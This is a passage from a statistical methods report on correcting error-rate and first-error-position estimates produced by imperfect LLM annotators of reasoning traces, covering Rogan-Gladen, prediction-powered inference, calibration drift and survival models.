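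In Kohli's main experiment, the nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. The majority was wrong on 36.9% of these and on 9.1% of the other 319. Checking every disputed item would therefore have found about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes, compared with about 191 from checking the same number at random. However, it would have meant checking 68% of the items and would have missed all 29 unanimous mistakes.

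Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the traces that every annotator passed. If they check 100 and find no errors, probably fewer than 3% of such traces contain one. When the task is to locate the first error, reviewers should also check traces that most annotators flag but at different steps. For these, they may only need to decide which step contains the first error.

### Consistency checks without reference labels

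Disagreement can also prove that some annotator is not good enough. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) proposes setting a minimum standard and checking whether any possible answer key would let all the annotators meet it. If none would, at least one of them falls short.

Suppose the standard is a sensitivity and specificity of at least 90%. On the same 100 traces, annotator A flags 40 and annotator B flags 10. A meets the standard only if it flags at most 10% of the clean traces, which requires at least 34 erroneous traces. B meets it only if it flags at least 90% of the erroneous traces, which allows at most 11. Both conditions can't hold, so at least one annotator fails.

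This check needs neither reference labels nor independent annotators, so shared errors cannot cause a false alarm. It doesn't show which annotator is at fault. Using 25 pairs of chatbot answers, Corrada-Emmanuel showed that two graders could not both be at least 50% accurate on every type of answer. A comparison with human votes confirmed that each grader was below 50% on at least one type.

Two annotators that agree on every trace may be making the same mistakes, so checking whether annotators agree can prove that they are unreliable but can't prove the opposite.

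### Why unanimous approval is not proof

Suppose 10% of traces contain an error, and each annotator has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. If three annotators err independently, only 0.3% of the traces they all pass contain an error. Suppose instead that 15% of the errors come from false beliefs that the policy shares with every annotator, while each annotator's overall rates stay the same. The figure then rises to 2.0%, and with nine annotators it is 2.6%. The extra annotators catch nearly all the other errors, but they also wrongly flag more clean traces, so the errors that everyone misses make up a slightly larger proportion of the traces that pass.

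Real panels show this pattern. Kohli's nine models were unanimously wrong on 29 items, although independent errors would have produced almost none. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), an annotator checked agents' replies for claims that nothing in the record supported, using a majority vote over three runs. The vote missed 42 such claims, 32 of which none of the runs had flagged.

Combining annotators with different designs may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing out reasoning. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of this agreement may reflect unstated conventions that the human raters followed, since the tasks included grading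 essays and dialogue.

An error is most likely to pass unanimously when the policy and every annotator treat the same false claim as true, as they might with the false cosine identity in math-22. Each added annotator that makes the same mistake makes the verdict look more secure. To catch such an error, researchers need a check that is independent of the shared mistake, such as an expert's label or a program that calculates both sides of the identity.

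## Correcting an estimated error rate

Suppose researchers want to know θ, the share of a policy's traces that contain an error. An annotator, or a panel with a fixed voting rule, flags a share *p* of the traces. It misses some errors and flags some traces that have none, so *p* usually differs from θ. If researchers know how often it does each, they can estimate θ from *p*.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

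Flags come from two sources, the errors that the annotator catches and the clean traces that it wrongly flags:

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one that flags clean traces as often as erroneous ones.

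In the example used throughout this section, an annotator flags 600 of 2,000 traces, so *p* is 0.30. Experts have labelled a separate calibration set with 100 erroneous and 200 clean traces. The annotator flagged 73 of the erroneous ones and 8 of the clean ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.96. The corrected rate is

θ = (0.30 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.73 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.69 = 37.7%

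By this estimate, about 754 of the 2,000 traces contain an error, and the 600 flags consist of 550 caught errors and 50 false alarms.

All three inputs are estimates, so their errors carry over to θ. The *delta method* approximates this by multiplying the error in each input by the rate at which θ changes with it. Here, one percentage point in *p* moves θ by 1/*J* = 1.45 points. One point in sensitivity moves it by θ/*J* = 0.55 points, and one point in specificity by (1 − θ)/*J* = 0.90. If the inputs are independent, the squared effects add up:

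Var(θ) ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀] / *J*²

Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of traces that only the annotator labelled, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of erroneous and clean calibration traces. In the example, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000105, 0.000280 and 0.000075. Dividing their sum by 0.69² gives a variance of 0.00097 and a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 95% interval is 37.7% ± 6.1 points. Treating the annotator's flags as the truth would give 30% ± 2 points, which excludes the corrected estimate.

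The sensitivity estimate contributes 61% of the variance because it is based on only 100 erroneous traces. Running the annotator on more traces would narrow the interval only a little, to about ±5.3 points with an unlimited number.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this estimator with a small adjustment to the interval: adding an imaginary success and failure to each count. The adjustment matters most when there are few labels. In this example, it moves the interval only slightly, from 31.6–43.8% to about 31.8–44.2%. The paper counts a correct answer as the positive case, so its specificity is sensitivity in this report.

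The direction of the uncorrected bias depends on the true error rate, θ. The flagged share equals θ only when missed errors and false alarms cancel, which for this annotator happens at θ = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.27), or about 13%. The flagged share is too high when θ is below that value and too low when θ is above it. If a policy's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the flagged share falls only from 17.8% to about 7.5%, so the improvement looks smaller than it is.

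### Reusing a calibration for another policy

The interval of ±6.1 points covers only sampling error. It is valid only if the annotator has the same sensitivity and specificity on the 2,000 traces as on the calibration set. If the experts labelled traces from an older policy, and the annotator catches only 60% of the new policy's subtler errors, the true rate is 0.26/0.56 = 46.4%, well outside the interval. More expert labels on the old policy's traces, or more annotator labels on the new policy's, would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

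Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this bias. In the terms used here,

bias = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / *J*

where the changes run from the old policy to the new one and *J* comes from the old calibration. With θ = 0.464 and a change of −0.13 in sensitivity, the bias is −8.7 points. With the same change and a *J* of 0.3, it would be −20 points.

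In this example, the bias stays below two points only if the sensitivities on the two policies agree to within about three points. Confirming this would take roughly 1,700 labelled errors from each policy, far more than a new calibration needs. A quick check with 100 labelled errors from each policy would be weak evidence, because a real drop in sensitivity from 0.73 to 0.60 would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

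Researchers should therefore redo the calibration for each policy, since an annotator's sensitivity can differ by tens of percentage points between policies. They should also redo it after training the same policy further or moving to a different kind of problem. Reusing an old calibration is defensible only for coarse questions, such as whether a policy errs in 5% or 50% of its traces.

### Prediction-powered inference

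Another approach estimates the annotator's net bias directly, without separating missed errors from false alarms. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any situation with a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions. Write *Y* for the human label and *Ŷ* for the annotator's, with 1 meaning "contains an error". For an error rate, the estimator is

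θ = *p* + average of (*Y* − *Ŷ*) over the calibration set

If the calibration traces are a random sample of the policy's traces, the last term equals, on average, the difference between *p* and θ, so the estimator is unbiased however bad the annotator is. Its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + Var(*Y* − *Ŷ*)/*m*, where *m* is the size of the calibration set.

Suppose the 300 calibration traces in the example are such a random sample. The experts found errors in 100 of them, and the annotator flagged 81, of which 73 were correct and 8 were wrong. The correction is (100 − 81)/300 = 6.3 points, so the estimate is 36.3%, with an interval of ±4.3 points.

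With a poor annotator, the correction can add more noise than the extra traces remove. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore introduced a weight λ:

θ = human error rate in the calibration set + λ × (*p* − flagged share of the calibration set)

Setting λ to 0 uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original estimator. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*) / [(1 + *m*/*n*) × Var(*Ŷ*)]

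In the example, the covariance is 73/300 − (1/3 × 0.27) = 0.153 and Var(*Ŷ*) is 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.197, so λ is 0.68. The annotator flagged a slightly larger share of the 2,000 traces (30%) than of the calibration set (27%), which suggests the calibration set happened to contain too few errors. The estimate therefore rises by 0.68 × 3 points, from 33.3% to 35.4%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
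|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, uncorrected | 30.0% | ±2.0 |
| 300 human labels alone | 33.3% | ±5.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 37.7% | ±6.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 36.3% | ±4.3 |
| PPI++ | 35.4% | ±3.9 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the annotator altogether and using only the human labels.

The corrected estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the annotator's set-up does not depend on the calibration labels. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), using the same data to build the predictor and to correct it makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers who choose a prompt because it did well on one set of labelled traces therefore need a different labelled set for the correction.

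### Which estimator to use

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the annotator is perfect. They also proved that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve with yes/no labels. Maximum likelihood, which fits θ, sensitivity and specificity to all the data at once, also achieves this minimum.

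Their formulas also show that, in large samples, PPI++ is equivalent to averaging the Rogan-Gladen estimate with the error rate among the human labels, each weighted by its precision (one over its variance). The gain comes from including the human-label error rate, because Rogan-Gladen uses the calibration set only to estimate the annotator's accuracy and ignores how many of the calibration traces contained errors. When *J* is small, the Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes very noisy, so PPI++ gives it almost no weight and relies almost entirely on the human labels.

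Chen and colleagues tested this in simulations with 2,000 items, of which people had labelled about 20, 100 or 200. The 90% intervals from all the corrected estimators contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended, although the figure for Rogan-Gladen was often higher when labels were scarce. When the judge was right on 60% of both kinds of item (*J* = 0.2), Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

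The same pattern appeared in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. Chen and colleagues used 10% of the votes for calibration, or about 40 to 50 per pair of chatbots, and repeated the analysis on 1,000 random splits. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and had close to 90% coverage. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true value, but at 76 to 96 points they were too wide to be useful in practice. For some combinations of judge and chatbots, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

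Lee and colleagues judged Rogan-Gladen more favourably. In 10,000 simulated datasets at each of 21 error rates, with a sensitivity of 0.7, a specificity of 0.9 and 200 calibration labels, its 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals' coverage for six models was between 95% and 99%. These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because wide intervals can still have good coverage.

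They argue for Rogan-Gladen mainly because it stays unbiased when errors are more or less common in the calibration set than in the traces under study. The rates often differ because researchers add erroneous traces to the calibration set to measure sensitivity. Suppose the experts in the example had labelled 150 erroneous and 150 clean traces, with the same sensitivity and specificity. Rogan-Gladen would still give 37.7%, but prediction-powered inference would give 41.5% and PPI++ 44.6%, because both treat the calibration set as a representative sample of the policy's traces.

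PPI++ is therefore better if researchers drew the calibration traces at random from the policy's own traces. If they chose traces to contain many errors, they need Rogan-Gladen, or weights that undo the selection. Neither method corrects for a change in sensitivity between policies. The robustness Lee and colleagues describe requires the annotator to behave the same way on both sets, and they acknowledge that differences in length or style could break this assumption.

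With very few human labels, some bias may be worth accepting. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) fit θ by maximum likelihood but restrict the annotator's error rates to intervals that have a 75% chance of containing the true rates, based on the calibration set. If the annotator caught 73 of 100 errors, the method would restrict its sensitivity to between about 67% and 78%. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other estimators that treat all items alike. A version that estimates error rates separately for different levels of the annotator's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

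### Dividing human labels between flagged and unflagged traces

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for splitting a fixed number of human labels between erroneous and clean traces. More labels go to the kind of trace that contributes more uncertainty. In the example, this would mean labeling about 158 erroneous and 142 clean traces instead of 100 and 200, which would narrow the interval from ±6.1 to ±5.6 points.

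In practice, nobody knows which traces are erroneous before labelling them. Researchers do know which ones the annotator flagged, so they can choose how many flagged and unflagged traces to send to experts. Let *v*₁ be the share of flagged traces that contain an error and *v*₀ the share of unflagged ones that do. Then

θ = *p* × *v*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *v*₀

and the variance is smallest when

flagged labels / unflagged labels = *p*√[*v*₁(1 − *v*₁)] / {(1 − *p*)√[*v*₀(1 − *v*₀)]}

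Each group should get labels in proportion to its size and to how much its traces vary. In the example, where *v*₁ is 0.92 and *v*₀ is 0.15, this rule assigns about 75 of 300 labels to flagged traces and 225 to unflagged ones. The resulting interval is ±4.0 points, compared with ±4.4 for an equal split. Unflagged traces get most of the labels because that group is larger and its missed errors are the main unknown.

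This allocation helps more when errors are rare. If the same annotator reads traces from a policy that errs in 5% of them, it flags 7.5% of the traces, and only about half of those flags are right. Flagged traces should then get about a quarter of the labels, over three times their share of all traces, which reduces the variance by about 30% compared with sampling at random. A pilot of perhaps 20 traces from each group gives rough values for *v*₁ and *v*₀.

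If researchers sample flagged and unflagged traces at different rates, they cannot compute sensitivity and specificity directly from the raw label counts. Suppose the experts in the example label 150 traces from each group. They would find about 138 errors in the flagged group and 22 in the unflagged one. The apparent sensitivity would be 138/160 = 86% instead of the true 73%, and the apparent specificity would be 91% instead of 96%. Putting these figures into the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an error rate of 27%, which is ten points too low. The formula for θ above avoids this mistake because it weights each group by its actual size.

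### How much human work an annotator can save

Let ρ be the correlation between the human and annotator labels. With unlimited annotator labels, PPI++ makes each human label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better with the same random samples. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the annotator's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the policy's work, so such an annotator can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

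If the annotator makes at least as many mistakes as the policy, at least half its flags are wrong. The annotator's mistakes are the errors it misses plus its false alarms, and the policy's errors are the ones the annotator misses plus the ones it catches. The missed errors count in both totals, so the annotator must raise at least as many false alarms as it catches errors.

In a set of 1,000 traces, 100 of which contain errors, the best possible annotator under this condition flags all 100 errors and 100 clean traces. The unflagged traces are then all clean, and each flagged trace has a 50% chance of containing an error. The variance per human label falls from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the annotator. As errors become rarer, this ratio of 1.8 approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

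The annotator in the running example makes mistakes on 35 of 300 traces, while the policy makes errors in 100 of them, so the limit doesn't apply. With the annotator, each human label is worth up to 2.2 human labels used alone, or 1.9 with only 2,000 annotated traces. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing how many human labels to collect. To get an interval of ±3 points in the example, researchers would need about 550 human labels with PPI++, compared with about 950 without the annotator.

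The annotator saves fewer human labels as policies improve. When a policy errs in 5% of its traces, the annotator makes slightly more mistakes than the policy, and each human label combined with the annotator's labels is worth at most 1.5 human labels alone.

The theorem also requires the annotator to be right at least half the time and to give yes/no verdicts. For graded scores, Dorner and colleagues proved the limit only for prediction-powered inference. If the annotator makes ε times as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises to 2/ε, so annotators could save much more work on tasks where checking an answer is far easier than producing it. The theorem also assumes random sampling. Sending more of the flagged traces to experts instead raises the value of a label in the 5% example from 1.5 to about 2.2.

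In practice, judges often saved fewer human labels than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues had strong 2024 models judge other models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With the judge's help, each human label was worth less than two labels used alone, except when the strongest judges marked a very weak model, Llama 2 7B. The value was also below two in every case when GPT-4 judged chatbot answers. High agreement with humans doesn't guarantee any saving, because when errors are rare, a judge that passes every trace also agrees with humans most of the time.

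Rogan-Gladen can beat human labels alone only above the same threshold. With unlimited annotator labels, it does so exactly when ρ² exceeds one half. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none reached that threshold. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did.

### Comparing two policies

Using one calibration to compare two policies can reverse their ranking if the annotator catches a smaller share of one policy's errors. With a shared calibration, the estimated difference in error rates is the difference in flagged shares divided by *J*. Suppose policy A is the one in the example, with 30% of its traces flagged and a true error rate of 37.7%. For policy B, the annotator has the same specificity but flags 28% of traces and catches only 60% of errors. B's true error rate is (0.28 − 0.04)/0.56 = 42.9%, which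 is 5.2 points higher than A's. With A's calibration, the estimate for B would be 34.8%, making B look 2.9 points better. With 20,000 traces from each policy, the interval around that wrong difference would be only about ±1.3 points.

Fiedler found this kind of reversal in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed. The shared calibration came from Qwen's answers. The table gives error rates, converted from the published accuracies. The estimates are medians from resampling, so the differences don't always match exactly.

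| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 23.4% | 28.2% | −4.8 |
| Flagged share | 30.1% | 17.4% | +12.7 (7.9 to 17.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | 75.6% | 42.3% | +33.0 (19.4 to 49.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | 42.5% | 42.3% | +0.2 (−52.8 to 63.5) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | 19.3% | 34.2% | −14.9 (−23.7 to −5.9) |

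Gemma 3 made fewer errors than Qwen, but the shared calibration made it look far worse. The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the correction counted the extra false alarms on Gemma as real errors. The low *J* for Qwen (0.38) then magnified the mistake. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference between them, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. Some of the judge's false alarms may have been justified, because Fiedler counted an answer as correct if the chosen option was right, while the judge assessed the reasoning.

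Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each policy and the difference between the two. A clearly nonzero difference rules out a shared calibration, as it did in biology. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet a shared calibration made Gemma 3 look worse by 8.9 points (3.0 to 15.6). So failing to detect a difference in *J* doesn't make a shared calibration safe, especially when the policies are close. It is better to calibrate on each policy separately, use PPI++, and have both policies attempt the same problems.

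A judge's uncorrected error flags can also reverse a ranking of models. Dorner and colleagues describe a judge that marks yes/no answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose every model under test is right wherever the judge is right. The models then disagree with the judge only on questions the judge gets wrong, and the best model disagrees most often. The judge counts each disagreement as an error, so it ranks the best model last.

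### Several traces per problem

The variance formulas above assume independent traces, but labels on traces from the same problem are usually correlated. Suppose the 2,000 traces come from 250 problems with eight traces each, and the correlation between flags on the same problem is 0.4. The variance of *p* is then 1 + 7 × 0.4 = 3.8 times as large, so the traces give as precise an estimate of *p* as 526 independent ones. The Rogan-Gladen interval widens from ±6.1 to ±7.8 points, even if every calibration trace comes from a different problem. If the calibration set also has several traces per problem, the interval widens further.

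A *bootstrap* by problem takes care of this without a separate formula for each estimator:

1. Draw 250 problems at random from the 250, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the traces and annotator labels of each problem that is drawn.
2. Do the same with the problems in the calibration set, keeping their human labels. If experts sampled flagged and unflagged traces at different rates, keep the sampling weights too.
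3. Recompute *p*, the sensitivity and specificity (or λ), and the corrected rate.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

When comparing two policies on the same problems, researchers should draw the same problems for both policies in each round. Both policies tend to fail on hard problems, and preserving this shared tendency usually narrows the interval for the difference between them. If the calibration and main sets share problems, one draw should cover both sets.

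Repeated runs of the annotator don't enlarge the sample. Fiedler ran Mistral Large five times on each answer in the main set and averaged the five verdicts before resampling. Counting the runs as separate items would have given the annotator too much weight in PPI++.

### Errors in the reference labels

All of these estimators assume that the human labels are correct. If the experts miss 10% of errors and the calibration set is a random sample, every estimate moves towards the rate the experts would have reported. A true rate of 37.7% is estimated as 33.9%, whether researchers use the human labels alone, Rogan-Gladen or PPI++. False alarms by the experts matter more when errors are rare, as in the earlier example where they made a true rate of 5% appear to be 6.9%.

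Missed errors also remove Rogan-Gladen's main advantage, which is that the calibration set can have a different share of errors from the target set. This works only if the measured sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that share. When experts miss errors, they label some erroneous traces clean, and the annotator's correct flags on those traces count as false alarms. Measured specificity therefore falls as the share of errors in the calibration set rises. Suppose half of the calibration traces in the example contain an error and the experts miss a random 10% of these errors. The annotator's specificity then appears to be 90% instead of 96%, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate falls to 31.5%, which is further from the truth than the experts' own rate of 33.9%.

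The effect of errors the experts missed is harder to notice if the annotator overlooks the same ones. If the annotator misses all of them, its sensitivity appears to be 81% instead of 73%. The corrected rate is still 33.9%, but the intervals become narrower because the annotator seems more reliable. Neither resampling nor a larger calibration set reveals the problem. Researchers can estimate its size by having a second group of experts, or a program where possible, recheck a random sample of the calibration traces, including some that both the experts and the annotator passed.

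## Correcting estimates of where the first error falls

A corrected error rate gives the share of traces that contain an error, but not where the first error in each trace falls. Three quantities describe its position. Let *T* be the step of a trace's first error, counting from 1.

- The *position distribution* is the share of traces with *T* = 1, *T* = 2 and so on, plus the share that are clean. It shows where a check would catch the most errors.
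- The *hazard* at step *t* is the share of traces with a first error at *t*, among those that reach *t* without one. It shows whether reasoning gets less reliable as it goes on.
- The *rate of wrong steps* is the number of wrong steps divided by the number of all steps. It allows comparisons between policies whose traces differ in length.

The first error can fall early on average even when every step is equally risky. If a policy has a constant hazard of 5%, meaning a 5% chance of erring at each step given no earlier error, the first error in a faulty 100-step trace falls on average at about step 19, because the policy has many chances to err before the middle. Only a hazard that falls over the trace would show that early steps are riskier.

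*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) estimates a hazard by fitting a logistic regression to data with one row for every step up to the event. Runs without the event contribute a row for each of their steps. The researchers could directly observe the event, which was an agent's choice to claim something instead of deferring, whereas a first error is known only through a label that may be wrong.

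As in Hard2Verify, the rate of wrong steps depends on whether steps that inherit an earlier error count as wrong. Counting them raises the rate from 21% to 41% in the data from *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025), which include some synthetic errors. Researchers cannot calculate either rate from an annotator that reports only the first error. If the annotator labels every step, the estimators for an error rate also work for steps, provided that researchers measure sensitivity under the same rule for inherited errors and resample whole problems.

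### How mistakes build up over steps

If an annotator has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, it will flag at least one step in 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33% of error-free 40-step traces. To keep that figure at 5%, it could wrongly flag only 0.13% of correct steps.

By the same arithmetic, a low false-alarm rate on short traces can become a high one on long traces. When Yeadon and colleagues showed annotators one step at a time, Fable 5 flagged 3.3% of clean traces. If those traces had ten steps each, the false-alarm rate was about 0.3% per step, and the same per-step rate would produce a false alarm in 29% of clean 100-step traces.

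A false alarm before a trace's first error makes the reported position too early. If the annotator misses the first error and flags a later step, perhaps because a consequence of the error looks suspicious there, the reported position is too late. If the annotator flags nothing, the trace is left out of the position data. This happens most often when the first error is near the end, because few later steps remain where its consequences could show.

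### From true positions to reported ones

To model these effects, let Se be the probability that the annotator flags the step with the first error, and Sp the probability that it does not flag a given correct step before that step. Let *r* be the probability that it flags any given step after the first error. If its decisions on different steps are independent, the probabilities for the position of its first flag in a trace of *n* steps are:

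| First flag | Probability if the first error is at step *t* |
|---|---|
| Too early, at step *u* | Sp^(*u*−1) × (1 − Sp) |
| On the right step | Sp^(*t*−1) × Se |
| Too late, at step *u* | Sp^(*t*−1) × (1 − Se) × (1 − *r*)^(*u*−*t*−1) × *r* |
| None | Sp^(*t*−1) × (1 − Se) × (1 − *r*)^(*n*−*t*) |

In a clean trace, the first row applies to every step, and the probability of no flag is Sp^*n*. The distribution that the annotator will report is the sum of these probabilities, each weighted by the share of traces with that true position.

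Take 1,000 traces of five steps, with Se = 0.70, Sp = 0.95 and *r* = 0.30.

| Step | True first errors | First flags | True hazard | Apparent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 63 | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 40 | 73 | 4.1% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 60 | 82 | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 100 | 97 | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| None | 700 | 594 | | |

The 90 flags on step 4 consist of 48 on real first errors, 8 late flags for earlier errors and 34 false alarms. Of the false alarms, 30 are in clean traces and 4 are in traces whose first error, at step 5, is missed because step 4 was flagged first.

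True first errors are five times as common at step 5 as at step 1, but the flags are spread almost evenly. The hazard of a first error rises sixfold, while the hazard estimated from the flags rises only about twofold. Among traces with an error, the first error is at step 3.67 on average, while the average flag is at step 3.21. False alarms cause nearly all of this shift. Without them, the average flag would be at step 3.73, slightly too late.

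### Inverting the confusion matrix

If we know a model's error rates, we can calculate the true distribution of first errors from the positions the model marks. The probabilities of marking each position, given the true one, form a confusion matrix with a row for each true position. This matrix and the observed distribution of marks give a set of equations to solve for the true distribution.

Step 1 shows the difficulty. The only possible flags there are correct ones and false alarms, so the equation is the Rogan-Gladen formula:

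share with a first error at step 1 = (0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 2.0%

If the specificity measured on the calibration set were 0.94 instead of 0.95, the corrected estimate would be 0.5%. At 0.93 it would be −1.1%, which is impossible. With 200 calibration traces that have a correct first step, chance error in the specificity alone gives the corrected estimate a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, more than the 2% being estimated. Errors in the step 1 estimate carry over into the estimates for later steps.

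Longer traces make the correction harder to estimate. A 40-step trace has 41 possible true answers (each step, or none) and 41 possible reported ones, so an unrestricted matrix of true against reported answers has 1,640 free entries. A hundred erroneous calibration traces would supply an average of two or three examples for each step's row.

Grouping positions into early, middle and late thirds leaves four categories, including "no error", and 12 free entries. In the five-step example, combining steps 1 and 2 gives an estimate of 6%, with a standard error of 3.1 points from uncertainty in the specificity. This is still imprecise, but the standard error is now about half the estimate, whereas before grouping it was larger than the estimate. Confusing neighbouring steps also no longer affects the result unless the steps are in different groups. The correction still requires errors to be spread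 within each group in roughly the same way in the calibration traces as in the traces under study.

First-error positions from traces of different lengths need a common scale before they are grouped. *ARCHER* (2026), on training small models to reason with tools, divides the position of the first wrong step, *t*, by the total number of steps, *n*. An error in the first step then scores 0.20 in a five-step trace but 0.025 in a 40-step one. Using (*t* − 0.5)/*n* halves that difference, and reporting short and long traces separately avoids it.

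### Survival models with imperfect tests

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when patients take an imperfect test at regular visits. Disease onset corresponds to the first error, each visit to a step, and a positive test to a flag. Meier, Richardson and Hughes (2003) published a model for such data. *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* (Wang, Hubbard and colleagues, 2017) sets out the model's likelihood and applies it to Alzheimer's disease.

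If the disease begins at visit *t* and the first positive test comes at visit *u*, the patient's record consists of *t* − 1 correct negatives, *u* − *t* misses and one detection. Its probability is

Sp^(*t*−1) × (1 − Se)^(*u*−*t*) × Se

The onset *t* is unknown, so the model averages over every possible onset, weighting each by its probability under the hazards, and includes the possibility that the patient never had the disease. It then finds the hazards that make the full set of records most probable. These estimates cannot be negative. Researchers can make the hazard follow a simple curve, so that a 40-step trace needs two or three parameters instead of 40. They can also let the hazard depend on the policy or the difficulty of the problem.

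The medical formula is the one in the earlier table, with *r* equal to Se. This suits a chronic disease, which is still present at the next visit. But after a first error in reasoning, later steps may be correct, or may follow correctly from a wrong value. Using a separate rate *r* is an adaptation for reasoning traces, and it needs testing on labelled traces before anyone relies on it.

Gu, Ma and Balasubramanian (2015), in *Semiparametric time to event models in the presence of error-prone, self-reported outcomes*, explain that if testing stops at the first positive, Se and Sp cannot be estimated together with the hazards. The same problem arises in the five-step example because the first flags supply only five independent proportions for eight unknowns (five true shares, Se, Sp and *r*). If testing continues on a fixed schedule, negatives after a positive carry information about the error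 rates, and the statistical model can estimate these rates and the hazards together. An annotator that labels every step therefore provides more information than one that names only the first error, but this helps only if the statistical model describes the steps after the error correctly. Otherwise, Se and Sp have to come from expert labels.

Gu and colleagues also simulated what happens when researchers ignore the errors. They compared two groups of patients whose true hazards differed, where 10% of the lower-risk group developed the disease. With a sensitivity of 0.75 and perfect specificity, the estimated difference was almost unbiased. With perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.75, the estimate was 90% too small and its confidence interval never contained the true difference. The corrected model removed most of the bias, but its standard error was 0.82, against 0.07 without the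 correction. False alarms can likewise make two policies look equally likely to err at each step when they aren't.

Small errors in the assumed specificity can also change the estimate. Gu and colleagues estimated how much statins raised the hazard of diabetes in data on 152,830 women. Changing the assumed specificity from 99.3% to 99.7% lowered the estimated hazard ratio from 2.05 to 1.73. Researchers who are unsure of an annotator's rates can repeat the analysis over a grid of plausible values, as Wang, Hubbard and colleagues recommend.

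Experts don't always have to locate the error. *An Augmented Likelihood Approach for the Discrete Proportional Hazards Model* (Boe and Shaw, 2021) combines frequent unreliable reports with a single reliable test, which may be done before the last report. For a reasoning trace, an expert could read only the first 20 steps and say whether they contain an error. A "yes" confines *T* to those steps, and a "no" rules them out. This takes less work than marking the exact step, and experts agree on it more often.

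### Estimates from a random sample of expert labels

Researchers can avoid modelling the annotator's mistakes if experts locate the first errors in a random sample of the traces under study. The mean position of the first error is the average step number at which it occurs, counting error-free traces as zero, divided by the share of traces with an error. Prediction-powered inference can use the expert labels to correct both the average and the share.

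In the five-step example, the annotator's average step number over all 1,000 traces is 1.305, and it flags 40.6% of them. Suppose experts label a further 200 traces at random. They find 62 errors, whose step numbers add up to 226, while the annotator flags 83 of these traces, with step numbers adding up to 268. Then

- corrected average step number = 1.305 + (226 − 268)/200 = 1.095
- corrected share with an error = 0.406 + (62 − 83)/200 = 0.301
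- mean position = 1.095 / 0.301 = 3.64

This is close to the true 3.67. The same method can estimate the hazard at step *t*, which is the share of traces whose first error is at step *t* divided by the share with no error before *t*. Bootstrapping by problem gives a confidence interval for either ratio.

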